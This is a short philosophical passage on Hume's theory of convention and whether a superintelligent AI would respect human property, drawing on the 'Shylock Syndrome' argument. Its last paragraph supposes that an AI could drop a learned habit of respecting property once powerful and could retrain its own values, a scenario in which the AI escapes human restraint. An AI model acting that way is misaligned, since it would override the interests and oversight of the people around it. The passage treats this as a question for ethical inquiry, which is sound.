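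In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* (2016), David Lawrence, César Palacios-González and John Harris raised a different worry, that artificial persons might have such a different nature that we couldn't live peacefully with them in the same place. They questioned the common assumption that any intelligent person, human or not, would have the same reasons to respect us as we have to respect one another. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Shylock appeals to what he shares with his enemies by asking whether he doesn't bleed when they prick him, but humans and an AI could make no such appeal to each other.

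The best reply is that Hume's convention requires a common interest, not a common nature. Very different creatures may even have less to quarrel over, as long as they don't need the same land and energy. People make contracts every day with companies, which can't be physically injured either. But companies are much easier to restrain than a superintelligent AI would be, because courts can imprison their people and seize their property.

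Hume's theory suggests one reason why such an AI might leave our things alone. People keep following general rules even when they no longer gain by it. An AI that had learned to respect property while it was weak might continue out of something like habit. Hume's sensible knave would advise it to drop the habit. An honest man can ignore that advice because he is glad to be honest. An AI might be able to retrain itself, so to keep the habit it would have to be glad of its own honesty in much the same way.
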